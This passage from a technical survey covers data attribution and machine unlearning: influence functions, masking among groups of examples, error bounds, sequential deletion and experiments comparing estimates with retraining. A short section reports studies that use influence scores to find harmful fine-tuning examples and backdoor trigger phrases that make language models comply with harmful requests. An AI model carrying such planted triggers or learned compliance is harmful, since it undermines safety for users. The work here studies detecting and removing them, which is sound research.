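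Let $m$ be the number of culprits left after the deletion. In one version of the case, the share of answers that show the behaviour is proportional to $m$. In the other, the share is $1-e^{-m/50}$, which rises steeply over the first hundred or so culprits and then levels off, because by then the model has learned the behaviour about as well as it can.

| Deletion | Culprits left | Behaviour if proportional | Behaviour if it levels off |
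|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100% | 99.995% |
| 500 random examples | about 487 | 97.5% | 99.994% |
| The 500 flagged examples | 300 | 60% | 99.75% |
| 93% of the culprits | 35 | 7% | about 50% |

In the proportional version, a list that is 60% wrong still removes 40% of the behaviour. In the other version, the same list removes almost none of it, and halving the behaviour takes a discovery rate of about 93%. Reaching that rate by random deletion would mean deleting 93% of the dataset. A developer who saw the behaviour persist might conclude that the attribution was worthless, even though it found responsible examples at sixteen times the rate of chance.

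The curve can also bend the other way. If a habit needs many examples to take hold, so that its frequency follows, say, $(m/500)^4$, then deleting the same 200 culprits cuts it to 13%. Unlearning experiments with deliberately incomplete forget sets give some evidence about which curve applies to a real behaviour.

The levelling-off curve also shows how much leave-one-out scores understate the effect of redundant documents. With all 500 culprits in the data, removing any one of them changes the behaviour by about one part in a million. The 500 scores would add up to about 0.0005, whereas deleting all the culprits together removes the behaviour completely.

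### Groups that mask one another

This gap between the sum of individual effects and the joint effect appears even in a straight-line fit, where exact formulas exist. Centre the data and fit a slope $\hat\beta$ by least squares. If example $i$ has input $x_i$ and residual $r_i$ (its distance above or below the line), then by a formula in Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, removing a set $S$ changes the slope by exactly

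$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the removed examples' pulls on the slope. The denominator is the curvature that the remaining examples supply. Influence functions have the same numerator but divide by the curvature of the full dataset. If the removed examples held 80% of the curvature, the true effect is five times the sum of their scores.

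Duplicates show how fast the discrepancy can grow. For $c$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, Hu and colleagues prove that removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each have 91 times the effect of a single copy, where adding up would give ten. Correcting every individual score for leverage, so that each matches leave-one-out exactly, does not help, because the error lies in the addition.

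Such groups can arise without an adversary. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and ten more from a small cluster far to the right. The slope fitted to all the points was 0.52, and dropping the ten changed it to −0.99. Given how they drew the data, the ten points account for about 96% of the variation in the horizontal variable, so their summed influence scores predict a change of less than 0.1 instead of 1.5. Influence functions and exact leave-one-out scores both flagged a mixture of distant and ordinary points and predicted that the slope would stay positive without them, which it did. When one distant point is removed, the other nine hold the line in place, an effect statisticians call masking. Huang and colleagues prove that as two points move further out together, the sum of their individual effects shrinks to zero while their joint effect approaches a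 fixed value, which can be large.

Summed scores can also err in the opposite direction, overestimating the effect of removing a group. Hu and colleagues describe cancellation, in which removing either of two examples raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing the more influential one alone. When the quantity of interest is a loss, removing too many examples can also push the model past the minimum. Suppose a model has a single parameter at 1, the loss of interest is $\theta^2/2$, and removing each of several similar examples lowers the parameter by 0.1. Each example's score predicts that removing it lowers the loss by 0.1, so the summed scores predict that removing ten lowers it by 1. This is impossible, because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. Removing twenty takes the parameter to −1 and returns the loss to 0.5.

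Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this overshoot. If $\delta_S$ is the summed parameter change for the group and $H_f$ the curvature of the target $f$, they estimate the effect as

$$\nabla f^{\top}\delta_S+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_S^{\top}H_f\,\delta_S$$

The added term contains a product for every pair of examples, which is positive when both push the target in similar ways. With this term, the estimate is correct in the one-parameter case: −0.5 for ten removals and 0 for twenty. On groups of similar examples, it improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six combinations of dataset and model, by up to 0.67. The models ranged from logistic regression to a small image network. But the estimate still takes $\delta_S$ from the ordinary influence formula, so it cannot detect masking that comes from lost curvature.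 An older correction for the parameter change was unstable in the paper's tests, and adding it to the new estimate made little difference or made the estimate substantially worse.

Overlap among the chosen examples can make a ranking do worse than random selection. The calculation with normal distributions could not show this because it averaged individual effects. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and measured its performance on seven tasks. The examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random examples and 66.9 for a selection that allowed for interactions. On a test of school mathematics, the model scored 19% with the top-ranked examples and 47% with random ones. Heo and colleagues chose data to add, whereas a correction usually removes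 data, but a list of near-duplicates is still a poor choice when the number of examples is limited and the harm has several separate sources.

### Searching for the right group

Checking every possible group is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking all sets of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. The usual alternative is a greedy search, which removes the most influential example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. Hu and colleagues found that this beat choosing the whole group from a single round of scores in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. They prove that greedy search can avoid cancellation in pairs but fails on some clusters of copies, because its first pick may not belong to the best group and it never reverses a pick.

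The greedy method may be enough for a developer who only needs the behaviour to fall, but not for one who wants to name the responsible examples. Huang and colleagues asked only whether dropping under 1% of the data could reverse a conclusion, and the greedy method with exact effects passed all their tests. Konrad and Kuschnig looked for the single most influential group of each size. For the slope problem, they found it exactly by ranking examples on $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$, taking the top $k$, setting $\eta$ to the resulting change in slope, and repeating until the group stopped changing. The second term accounts for the curvature lost when an example is removed. The procedure usually took about three rounds, even with a million examples. In data from seven trials of small loans, the greedy method often came close to the largest possible effect but chose different people. In one trial, in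 Mongolia, an early wrong choice left it well short of the largest effect at every later step.

None of these exact results carries over to a language model. If Rosser and Lee had re-scored after every deletion, removing their top 10% would have taken 2,500 rounds, each with its own training run.

### Errors in an unlearning step

With $H$ again the Hessian of the average training loss, an influence step unlearns the forget set $S$ by moving the parameters to

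$$\theta^\star+H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star)$$

A Newton step uses the same gradients but replaces $H$ with the Hessian of the retain set, also divided by $n$. In least squares, it therefore accounts for the shrinking denominator and gives exactly the retrained model, even for masked groups. However, it requires a new matrix inverse for every forget set.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a compromise in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. They compute the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing each influence estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, suitably defined. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five classification datasets. Two of the datasets had about as many examples as the model had parameters, and the other three had roughly three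 to five times as many. Ordinary influence functions typically understated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled ones came close to it. Their guarantee assumes that the gradients and curvatures of different examples barely overlap, so it does not cover clusters of near-duplicates.

For a small forget set, theory limits the error of the influence step. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, adapt earlier results to show that the predicted and true changes in test loss differ by at most

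$$C\left(\frac{|S|}{n}\right)^2$$

The change itself is usually proportional to $|S|/n$, so the relative error shrinks with the forget set. Going from 1% of the data to 0.1% cuts the bound a hundredfold and the effect about tenfold. The theorem assumes that:

- the training loss has a unique minimum, and still has one after small changes in the examples' weights;
- the inverse of the Hessian stays bounded over the whole region in which the retrained models lie;
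- the gradients and Hessians of single examples are bounded, and the curvature does not change abruptly as the parameters move.

The constant $C$ absorbs all of this, and it can be very large. The ten distant points in Huang and colleagues' data were about 1% of the total, yet summing their influences missed nearly all of the effect of removing them. This is consistent with the theorem, because removing those points eliminates almost all the curvature and so makes the inverse Hessian about 25 times larger.

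The standard bound for a Newton step shows the role of curvature more openly. For $k$ removed examples, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, state it as

$$\lVert\theta_{-S}-\theta_{\mathrm{Newton}}\rVert=O\big(C_{\mathrm{Lip}}\,C_{\mathrm{op}}^{3}\,k^{2}\,C_{\ell}^{2}\big)$$

Here $\theta_{-S}$ is the retrained model, $C_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ measures how fast the Hessian changes, $C_\ell$ is the largest gradient of a single example, and $C_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest size of the inverse Hessian anywhere in the parameter space. The bound is proportional to the cube of $C_{\mathrm{op}}$, so halving the lowest curvature makes it eight times as large. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) contains an early version of the bound, with the same cubic dependence but on the strength of regularisation.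 In its experiments, the Newton error was mostly tiny, even where the influence error was large.

Bounds of this type are very pessimistic. Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global condition with a local one, so that the loss needs to be strongly convex and smooth only around the Newton step. They then work out the errors from removing $k$ examples in logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed inputs, where both $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$. For a random forget set, the Newton error is of order $kd/n^2$. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the influence error is of order $k^{1/2}d^{3/2}/n^2$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$. With a hundred times as many parameters as removed examples, the influence step would be about ten times further from the retrained model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

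### A wrong inverse Hessian

All of these bounds assume the exact Hessian, which nobody has for a large network. Suppose the lowest curvature is $\mu>0$ and the developer uses an approximation that is off by at most $\nu$ in any direction, with $\nu<\mu$. Writing $\delta$ for the exact influence step and $\hat\delta$ for the one taken, a line of matrix algebra gives

$$\lVert\hat\delta-\delta\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\nu}{\mu-\nu}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

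With $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.01$, the step is wrong by at most 11% of its length. With $\nu=0.09$, the error can be nine times the step's length, and once $\nu$ reaches $\mu$, it has no upper limit. This error from the Hessian is proportional to the step, so shrinking the forget set does not reduce the relative error. Shrinking the forget set does reduce the error from the straight-line approximation, and reduces it faster than the effect. The Hessian error is therefore likely to be the larger of the two when only a few examples are deleted.

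Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026) accept such errors in *Obliviate* and try to repair them afterwards. To unlearn user data from recommendation systems, they replace the Hessian with a diagonal matrix built from the squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already tracks, then keep only a low-rank version of the step. They divide the resulting error into what the second-order approximation leaves out, the error in the curvature, and what the low-rank projection discards. Because the step alone can damage recommendations, a second stage trains the small component added to the model to rank the deleted items low while matching the original model on a sample of retained data. This second stage makes the method depend less on the Hessian, but the result then reflects the new training objective as well as the influence estimate.

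Deep networks break the conditions for all these guarantees. Some curvatures are near zero and others are negative, so $\mu$ is not positive and $C_{\mathrm{op}}$ has no useful limit. Damping makes the derivation valid again, but the result is then a bound on the distance to a damped step instead of to the retrained model. Even the local theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins guarantees only a nearby local minimum when the loss is not convex, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one.

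The bounds also take the forget set as given. If attribution has wrongly put 300 examples into it, a perfect Newton step removes their influence perfectly too. Kleiman and colleagues use influence scores to shrink the forget set, leaving out low-scoring examples to save up to half of the computing time. In their tests on images and text, this did not harm privacy or accuracy. In other datasets, masking could cause the same filter to leave out a whole group of redundant examples that are responsible for the problem.

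### Successive requests

Developers often correct a model more than once, as new complaints or deletion requests arrive. Scores computed once and reused go out of date. If ten requests arrive, one for each of the ten copies with leverage 0.09, ten influence steps based on the original scores move the model only a tenth of the way to the retrained one. Recomputing the Newton step after each request would leave no error in this linear case, but in a network each step starts from a model that is already slightly wrong.

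Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, analyse this build-up for a model that learns a series of tasks. Each task's training includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the previous parameters. If two versions of the model differ by $\delta$ before a task whose loss has curvature $\mu$, they differ afterwards by about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\,\delta$$

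With $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, ten later tasks shrink a difference to 39% of its size. With $\mu=-0.1$, they make it almost three times as large. To delete an old task, the method takes the parameter change that the task originally caused, multiplies it by the factor by which each later task shrinks or enlarges a difference, and subtracts the result. An error in the estimated curvature therefore compounds with each later task. If the true curvature is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, then after twenty tasks 15% of the original change remains, but the method subtracts 38%.

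The order of the requests also matters. When a request concerns a task that the model learned before the previous deletion, that task had already affected the previous correction, so that correction must now be corrected too. Hu, Duan and Zhang compared two schedules that deleted the same tasks from an image classifier trained on 30 tasks in turn. With Gauss-Newton curvature, the out-of-order schedule left the classifier about twice as far from the retrained model as the other one did.

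They also show that a loose bound leads to more noise than necessary. Certified unlearning adds enough random noise to the parameters to hide any remaining difference from the retrained model, and the bound on that difference determines how much. In one of their tests, the bound was 0.0222 and the actual difference was 0.0040, so the model received more than five times as much noise as it needed. If the conditions behind a bound fail, the noise may be too small for the certificate to hold.

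### Training in stages

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that, when a model was trained in stages, local unlearning methods cannot guarantee that it will behave as if retrained without the forget set, even if the forget set is exactly right. Local methods are common and use only gradients on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on those examples step by step.

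Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. Train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. The two end with different parameters, because many settings fit the data and each stage stays close to the result of the one before. Now apply gradient ascent to both with the same forget set of $k$ examples, whose inputs form the matrix $X_U$. The labels cancel when one model is subtracted from the other, and after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ the difference is

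$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\Big)^{t}\Delta_0$$

Differences between the two models grow exponentially in directions that the forget set covers. At 10% growth per step, they are 117 times as large after 50 steps, so the two models cannot both stay close to one retrained model.

The method still fails if each training order is compared with its own retrained model. The distance between the two retrained models is fixed while the unlearned models keep moving apart, so at least one unlearned model must eventually miss its target. A better objection to the theorem is that gradient ascent on a squared loss has no natural stopping point and ruins any model if it runs long enough. The theorem does not exclude a good result after a few steps.

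Yu and colleagues therefore looked at short runs in language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last in the training order, then used them as the forget set for gradient ascent and two related methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was weakest when the refusals had come last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-probability of refusing fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. For the two largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. In a smaller model, the order also affected whether unlearning one wording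 of an unsafe answer made a second wording with the same meaning unlikely, which happened in two of six training orders.

The experiments show that the outcome depends on training history, but not which history gives the better result, because they do not compare any of these models with a retrained one. The theorem also leaves out methods that use the retain set, such as an influence or Newton step, which uses it through the Hessian. But a Hessian computed only at the finished model contains no record of the order of training either. Hu, Duan and Zhang avoid the problem by storing curvature and parameter changes for every task, which in the Gauss-Newton version took about six times as much peak memory as retraining. A developer who has only the finished model and a list of the examples blamed for a behaviour cannot do that. If local unlearning then fails to remove the behaviour, that is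 weak evidence against the list, because unlearning the same examples might have worked on a model trained on the same data in a different order.

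## Experiments that check influence estimates against retraining

The theory explains why influence estimates can go wrong, but measuring the error in a particular network requires retraining it. Reported agreement between predicted and actual changes ranges from near-perfect to none. Much of that variation comes from the test setup, such as how many examples researchers delete at a time and whether they retrain from scratch or from the finished model.

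### Single deletions in small models

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, began with an easy case, logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained on 55,000 images and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, helpful or harmful, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions. They also matched when a sampling method called LiSSA approximated the inverse-Hessian calculation, even though LiSSA left out some of the training images.

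Koh and Liang next tested a small convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters. They deleted the 100 most influential images one at a time, but instead of retraining from scratch, they continued training the finished model for another 30,000 steps. The influence estimates again tracked the results.

Every training image in these tests had an extreme score, so the tests could reveal images wrongly flagged as influential, but not influential images with low scores.

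### Larger networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) observed that this small network was one of the few deep models in which anyone had shown influence functions to work. They repeated the test on larger and larger networks.

The smallest dataset Basu and colleagues used was Iris, which describes 150 flowers of three species by four measurements each. The networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so any disagreement between the estimates and retraining could not come from approximating its inverse. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, deleted training examples one at a time, and trained for another 7,500 steps after each deletion. They measured the effect on the test flower with the highest loss and compared predicted and actual changes for the top sixth of the training examples.

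With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, so Basu and colleagues suggested that high curvature made the straight-line approximation fail.

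They next trained Koh and Liang's network on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the predictions were fairly good for the 100 training images with the highest scores, but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile. This is mildly encouraging for deletion, which depends on the highest scores. But even for the top training images, the rank correlation varied with the test image, from 0.92 for one to 0.38 for another. A developer who finds the scores reliable for one unwanted answer therefore can't assume they are reliable for the next.

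For the standard architectures, Basu and colleagues used the 40 highest-scoring training images and two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks are ordered roughly from smallest to largest, and the entries are rank correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
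|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The smallest network did best and ResNet-50 did poorly almost everywhere. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four did better without it. Small differences in the table mean little. With only 40 training images, unrelated rankings produce a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so none of ResNet-50's results on MNIST is clearly different from zero.

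The last test used ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, and a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. Basu and colleagues picked two test photographs, deleted the 50 training photographs with the highest influence scores for each, one at a time, and trained for two more epochs after each deletion. The correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in loss were below 0.15. However, when they trained for two more epochs without deleting anything, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Deleting one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that stands out against changes of this size. The ImageNet measurements were therefore too noisy to confirm or refute the influence estimates.

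Basu and colleagues suggested deleting groups of training examples instead of single ones, since a group has a larger effect. In their preliminary test with ResNet-18, the correlations were still low, ranging over groups of various sizes from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of the photograph set.

### Which of these conclusions survive

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected that the validation procedure caused some of the fragility. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. Epifano's group repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, with different random starting points, and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth.

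Epifano and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment exactly, though. They selected the 40 training examples with the highest loss, regardless of influence. After each deletion they retrained only the last layer, and they computed influence only for that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier with a convex loss, however deep the network is, which removes much of the difficulty that depth might cause. The 50 repetitions show that the original Iris trends need more evidence, but leave open whether depth harms influence estimates when the whole network is retrained.

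In Hong and colleagues' digit classifiers, greater depth lowered the LDS even with the exact Hessian. The evidence for curvature as the explanation is weaker. Epifano and colleagues write that the largest eigenvalue grew with network size while accuracy did not change, but in the caption of the corresponding figure they report no difference in the eigenvalue.

The finding that influence estimates are poor for larger networks has better support. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repetitions, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and the estimates became much less accurate as the number of parameters grew. Weight decay also helped in their Iris experiment, but the estimates were still poor for their larger networks, all of which used it. They did not examine how accuracy varies between test examples, because they always used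 the one with the highest loss, so the earlier finding of variation still stands.

They also criticised how the field measures agreement. Two experiments they compared had the same rank correlation, about 0.85 in absolute value, but the predicted and actual changes were close apart from their scale in one and differed substantially in the other. A rank correlation is therefore no evidence about effect sizes, though this matters less for deletion.

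Their objection to continuing from the finished model is more serious. During this extra training, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, as if the network had left the minimum that the influence formula describes. In the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the starting point was a major source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. Basu and colleagues had defended starting from the finished model because, in their check, it gave similar correlations to retraining from scratch.

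Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the validation is flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. That goes too far as a guide to corrections, because a flawed test doesn't show that the scores are accurate either. Someone about to delete data needs evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting it.

### Language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence functions could find the examples responsible for behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They compared three gradient-based scores with a similarity score that compares the model's internal states on the training example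 and the query. The gradient-based scores were LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation designed for LoRA), and the plain product of two gradients, with no Hessian.

In the first task, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with ordinary instructions. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixture, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone, so the 20 examples together caused the increase. For each harmful answer, Li and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked training example was harmful and how many of the 20 harmful examples appeared in the top 20. The second measure gives the discovery rate for a developer who flags exactly 20 examples.

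When half the training data was harmful, all the methods usually ranked a harmful example first. The results below are for the hardest mixture, in which 8% of the data was harmful.

| Score | Llama 2, top example harmful | Llama 2, discovery rate | Mistral, top example harmful | Mistral, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
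| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| Random choice | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

On Llama 2, two of the gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first far less often than random choice would. Noise alone would not do that, so their scores must have been systematically too high for some of the ordinary examples. Ranking by similarity almost always put a harmful example first, but its advantage shrank further down the list. On Mistral, the top 20 examples by similarity included only about three of the 20 harmful ones. A developer who deleted those top 20 would leave about 17 harmful examples in the data.

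The second task covered emotions in sentences, grammatical transformations and arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues counted a result as right if the top training example was in the same class as the query. On Llama 2, the influence methods were right 27% to 33% of the time for emotions, 14% to 39% for grammar and at least 98% for arithmetic. Similarity was right 88.5%, 100% and 100% of the time, respectively. The third task tested backdoors, which are phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. With one such phrase in the data, the influence methods found a matching example 72% or 73% of the time on Llama 2. With five phrases, this fell to between 26% and 43%, while similarity stayed at 100%.

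These tasks assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query, rather than comparing scores with leave-one-out retraining. This assumption favours similarity scores by design. It can fail, as in Koh and Liang's digit experiment, where some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise a particular test image as a 7. In their one check that involved training, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by similarity gave better results for emotions and grammar, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This supports using similarity to choose useful data, though not necessarily to find every cause of a fault.

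Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the failures:

1. The Hessian has low rank in such large models, so damping makes its inverse almost the same as a constant times the identity matrix. The score then reduces to the plain gradient product.
2. Fine-tuning does not reach a clear point of convergence, and gradients become unreliable. As training went on, the accuracy of the influence scores fluctuated while that of similarity remained high.
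3. Influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and ordinary fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data changed how it handled dangerous requests.

Their scores fit the first explanation, since LiSSA and the gradient product gave nearly identical results. But low rank alone is not enough to produce this effect. In a direction with curvature 10 and damping 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.1, while the constant would be 10. With Gauss-Newton curvature, the training gradients lie entirely in directions that have curvature, so the constant is a good approximation only if the damping is much larger than the curvature in those directions. The third argument is weaker because the last step of the influence formula depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its length,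 so two changes of equal length can have quite different predicted effects.

A year earlier, Grosse and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result using a different reference, the proximal Bregman response. They first compared influence scores with this reference on small regression tasks and image classifiers. For each of ten measurements, they took 500 random training examples, so that they did not test only those with high scores. They then repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC and LiSSA were about equally accurate, and both agreed better with the reference than the gradient product did. EK-FAC was much faster when there were many queries.

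The Hessian helped in Grosse and colleagues' tests but made little difference in those of Li and colleagues. The two sets of experiments differ in the models, the parameters they cover, the amount of damping and how they define a correct score. The results are compatible, because a score can be close to the proximal Bregman response and still fail to identify the training examples responsible for the model's behavior.

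### Differentiating through the training run

Accuracy rose sharply in 2025, when researchers found a way to compute the influence of each example through a whole training run instead of estimating it at the end. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the run as one long calculation that starts from the weights of the training examples and ends with the behaviour. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, including the parameters and anything the optimiser stores, let $w$ be the vector of example weights, and let $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$ be the next step. If $f$ is the final behaviour, the chain rule gives

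$$\frac{df}{dw}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,w)}{\partial w}$$

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the sensitivity of the behaviour to the final state. It works out how the weights of the examples in the last batch affected that state, then carries the sensitivity back one step. Repeating this for every step and adding up the contributions gives each example's exact influence, meaning the effect of a very small change in its weight. The calculation doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and the model need not have converged.

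Storing every state would take too much memory for a large model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced an algorithm that makes the calculation practical by keeping a small number of states and recomputing the others when it needs them. The paper applied the algorithm to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

Ilyas and Engstrom first tested the method on ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted random sets of 1% of the training images, retrained, and obtained an average LDS of 0.96 over 50 test images, compared with about 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on about 270,000 instruction examples. The LDS was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. These figures can't be compared with Basu and colleagues' correlations, because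 those were computed over single deletions instead of random subsets.

The predictions were also accurate in absolute terms. TRAK and EK-FAC gave values of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same chart. For a developer who uses scores to set weights or decide how much data to delete, accurate magnitudes may matter as much as the better ranking.

One condition on these results is that the randomness must stay fixed, so that the original and retrained models share the same starting parameters and order of data. This removes the noise between runs, but it also means that the prediction concerns one particular run and doesn't cover retraining with a new random seed. For that case, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores over several seeds, each of which needs its own training run and backward pass.

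Training must also respond smoothly to changes in the weights, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures do not respond this way, which fits the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured. One can often make a procedure smooth, for instance by adding a constant to a denominator in the Adam optimiser, but finding a suitable modification can take work. Another option is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but the scores then leave out the effect of everything the model learned earlier.

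Finally, the deletion must be small. The LDS declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data. Rosser and Lee deleted 10% and 25%, well beyond the range in which the method was almost perfect. They also removed the documents with the highest scores, whose effects mostly push in the same direction. In a random set of the same size, many effects cancel, so a targeted deletion probably moves the model further and increases the error of the straight-line estimate.

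### The price of many queries

MAGIC needs one backward pass for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single test image on CIFAR-10, the pass took 15 minutes on one processor, while the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, took 20 to 100 times longer. But the compute they need stays roughly the same as queries are added, while MAGIC needs as much compute for 500 queries as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

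This is less of an obstacle for corrections. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* points out that a single pass can measure any weighted sum of queries, because differentiation is linear. If a developer represents an unwanted habit by the average log-probability of sample answers to 100 questions, measuring that average takes only one pass. Separate passes are needed only to find out which examples affect which answers.

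For the latter case, the paper proposes two ways to estimate the scores for many queries from a limited number of passes. Both measure selected combinations of queries and reconstruct the individual scores from those measurements. MAGE is designed to minimize the total error in the scores, and SPELL is designed to achieve a high average LDS. Each combination also needs a forward pass through training. The paper tested both methods on ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. It used 500 queries and 300 retrained models for each deletion size.

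| Method | Backward passes for 500 queries | LDS, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | LDS, CIFAR-10, 5% removed | LDS, TinyStories, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

MAGIC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a little lower here than in the original test, and it falls noticeably when 5% of the images are removed. On TinyStories, removing 5% of the examples did not change its accuracy. The TinyStories run fine-tuned a pretrained model on far fewer examples, which may have kept the effects of removal closer to linear. The TinyStories result is more relevant to a developer who wants to correct fine-tuning, although it comes from a small language model and random deletions.

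MAGE's results also show that influence estimates can be poor for most queries even when the overall error is small. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE captured about 97% of the total squared size of the influence scores, but its LDS was only 0.34. A few test images have much larger influence scores than the others and dominate the total. MAGE estimates the scores for those images accurately, but the LDS weights every image equally, so poor estimates for the other images lower it.

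### Methods that need only the finished model

All the methods that differentiate through training require rerunning it in a controlled way. When that is impossible, the gains are smaller. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions closely predicted the effects of deleting training examples in logistic regression and took almost no extra computing time. The inputs were features from pretrained networks or word counts, and the deletions included clusters of similar examples as well as random sets. Some visible errors remained on a set of sound recordings.

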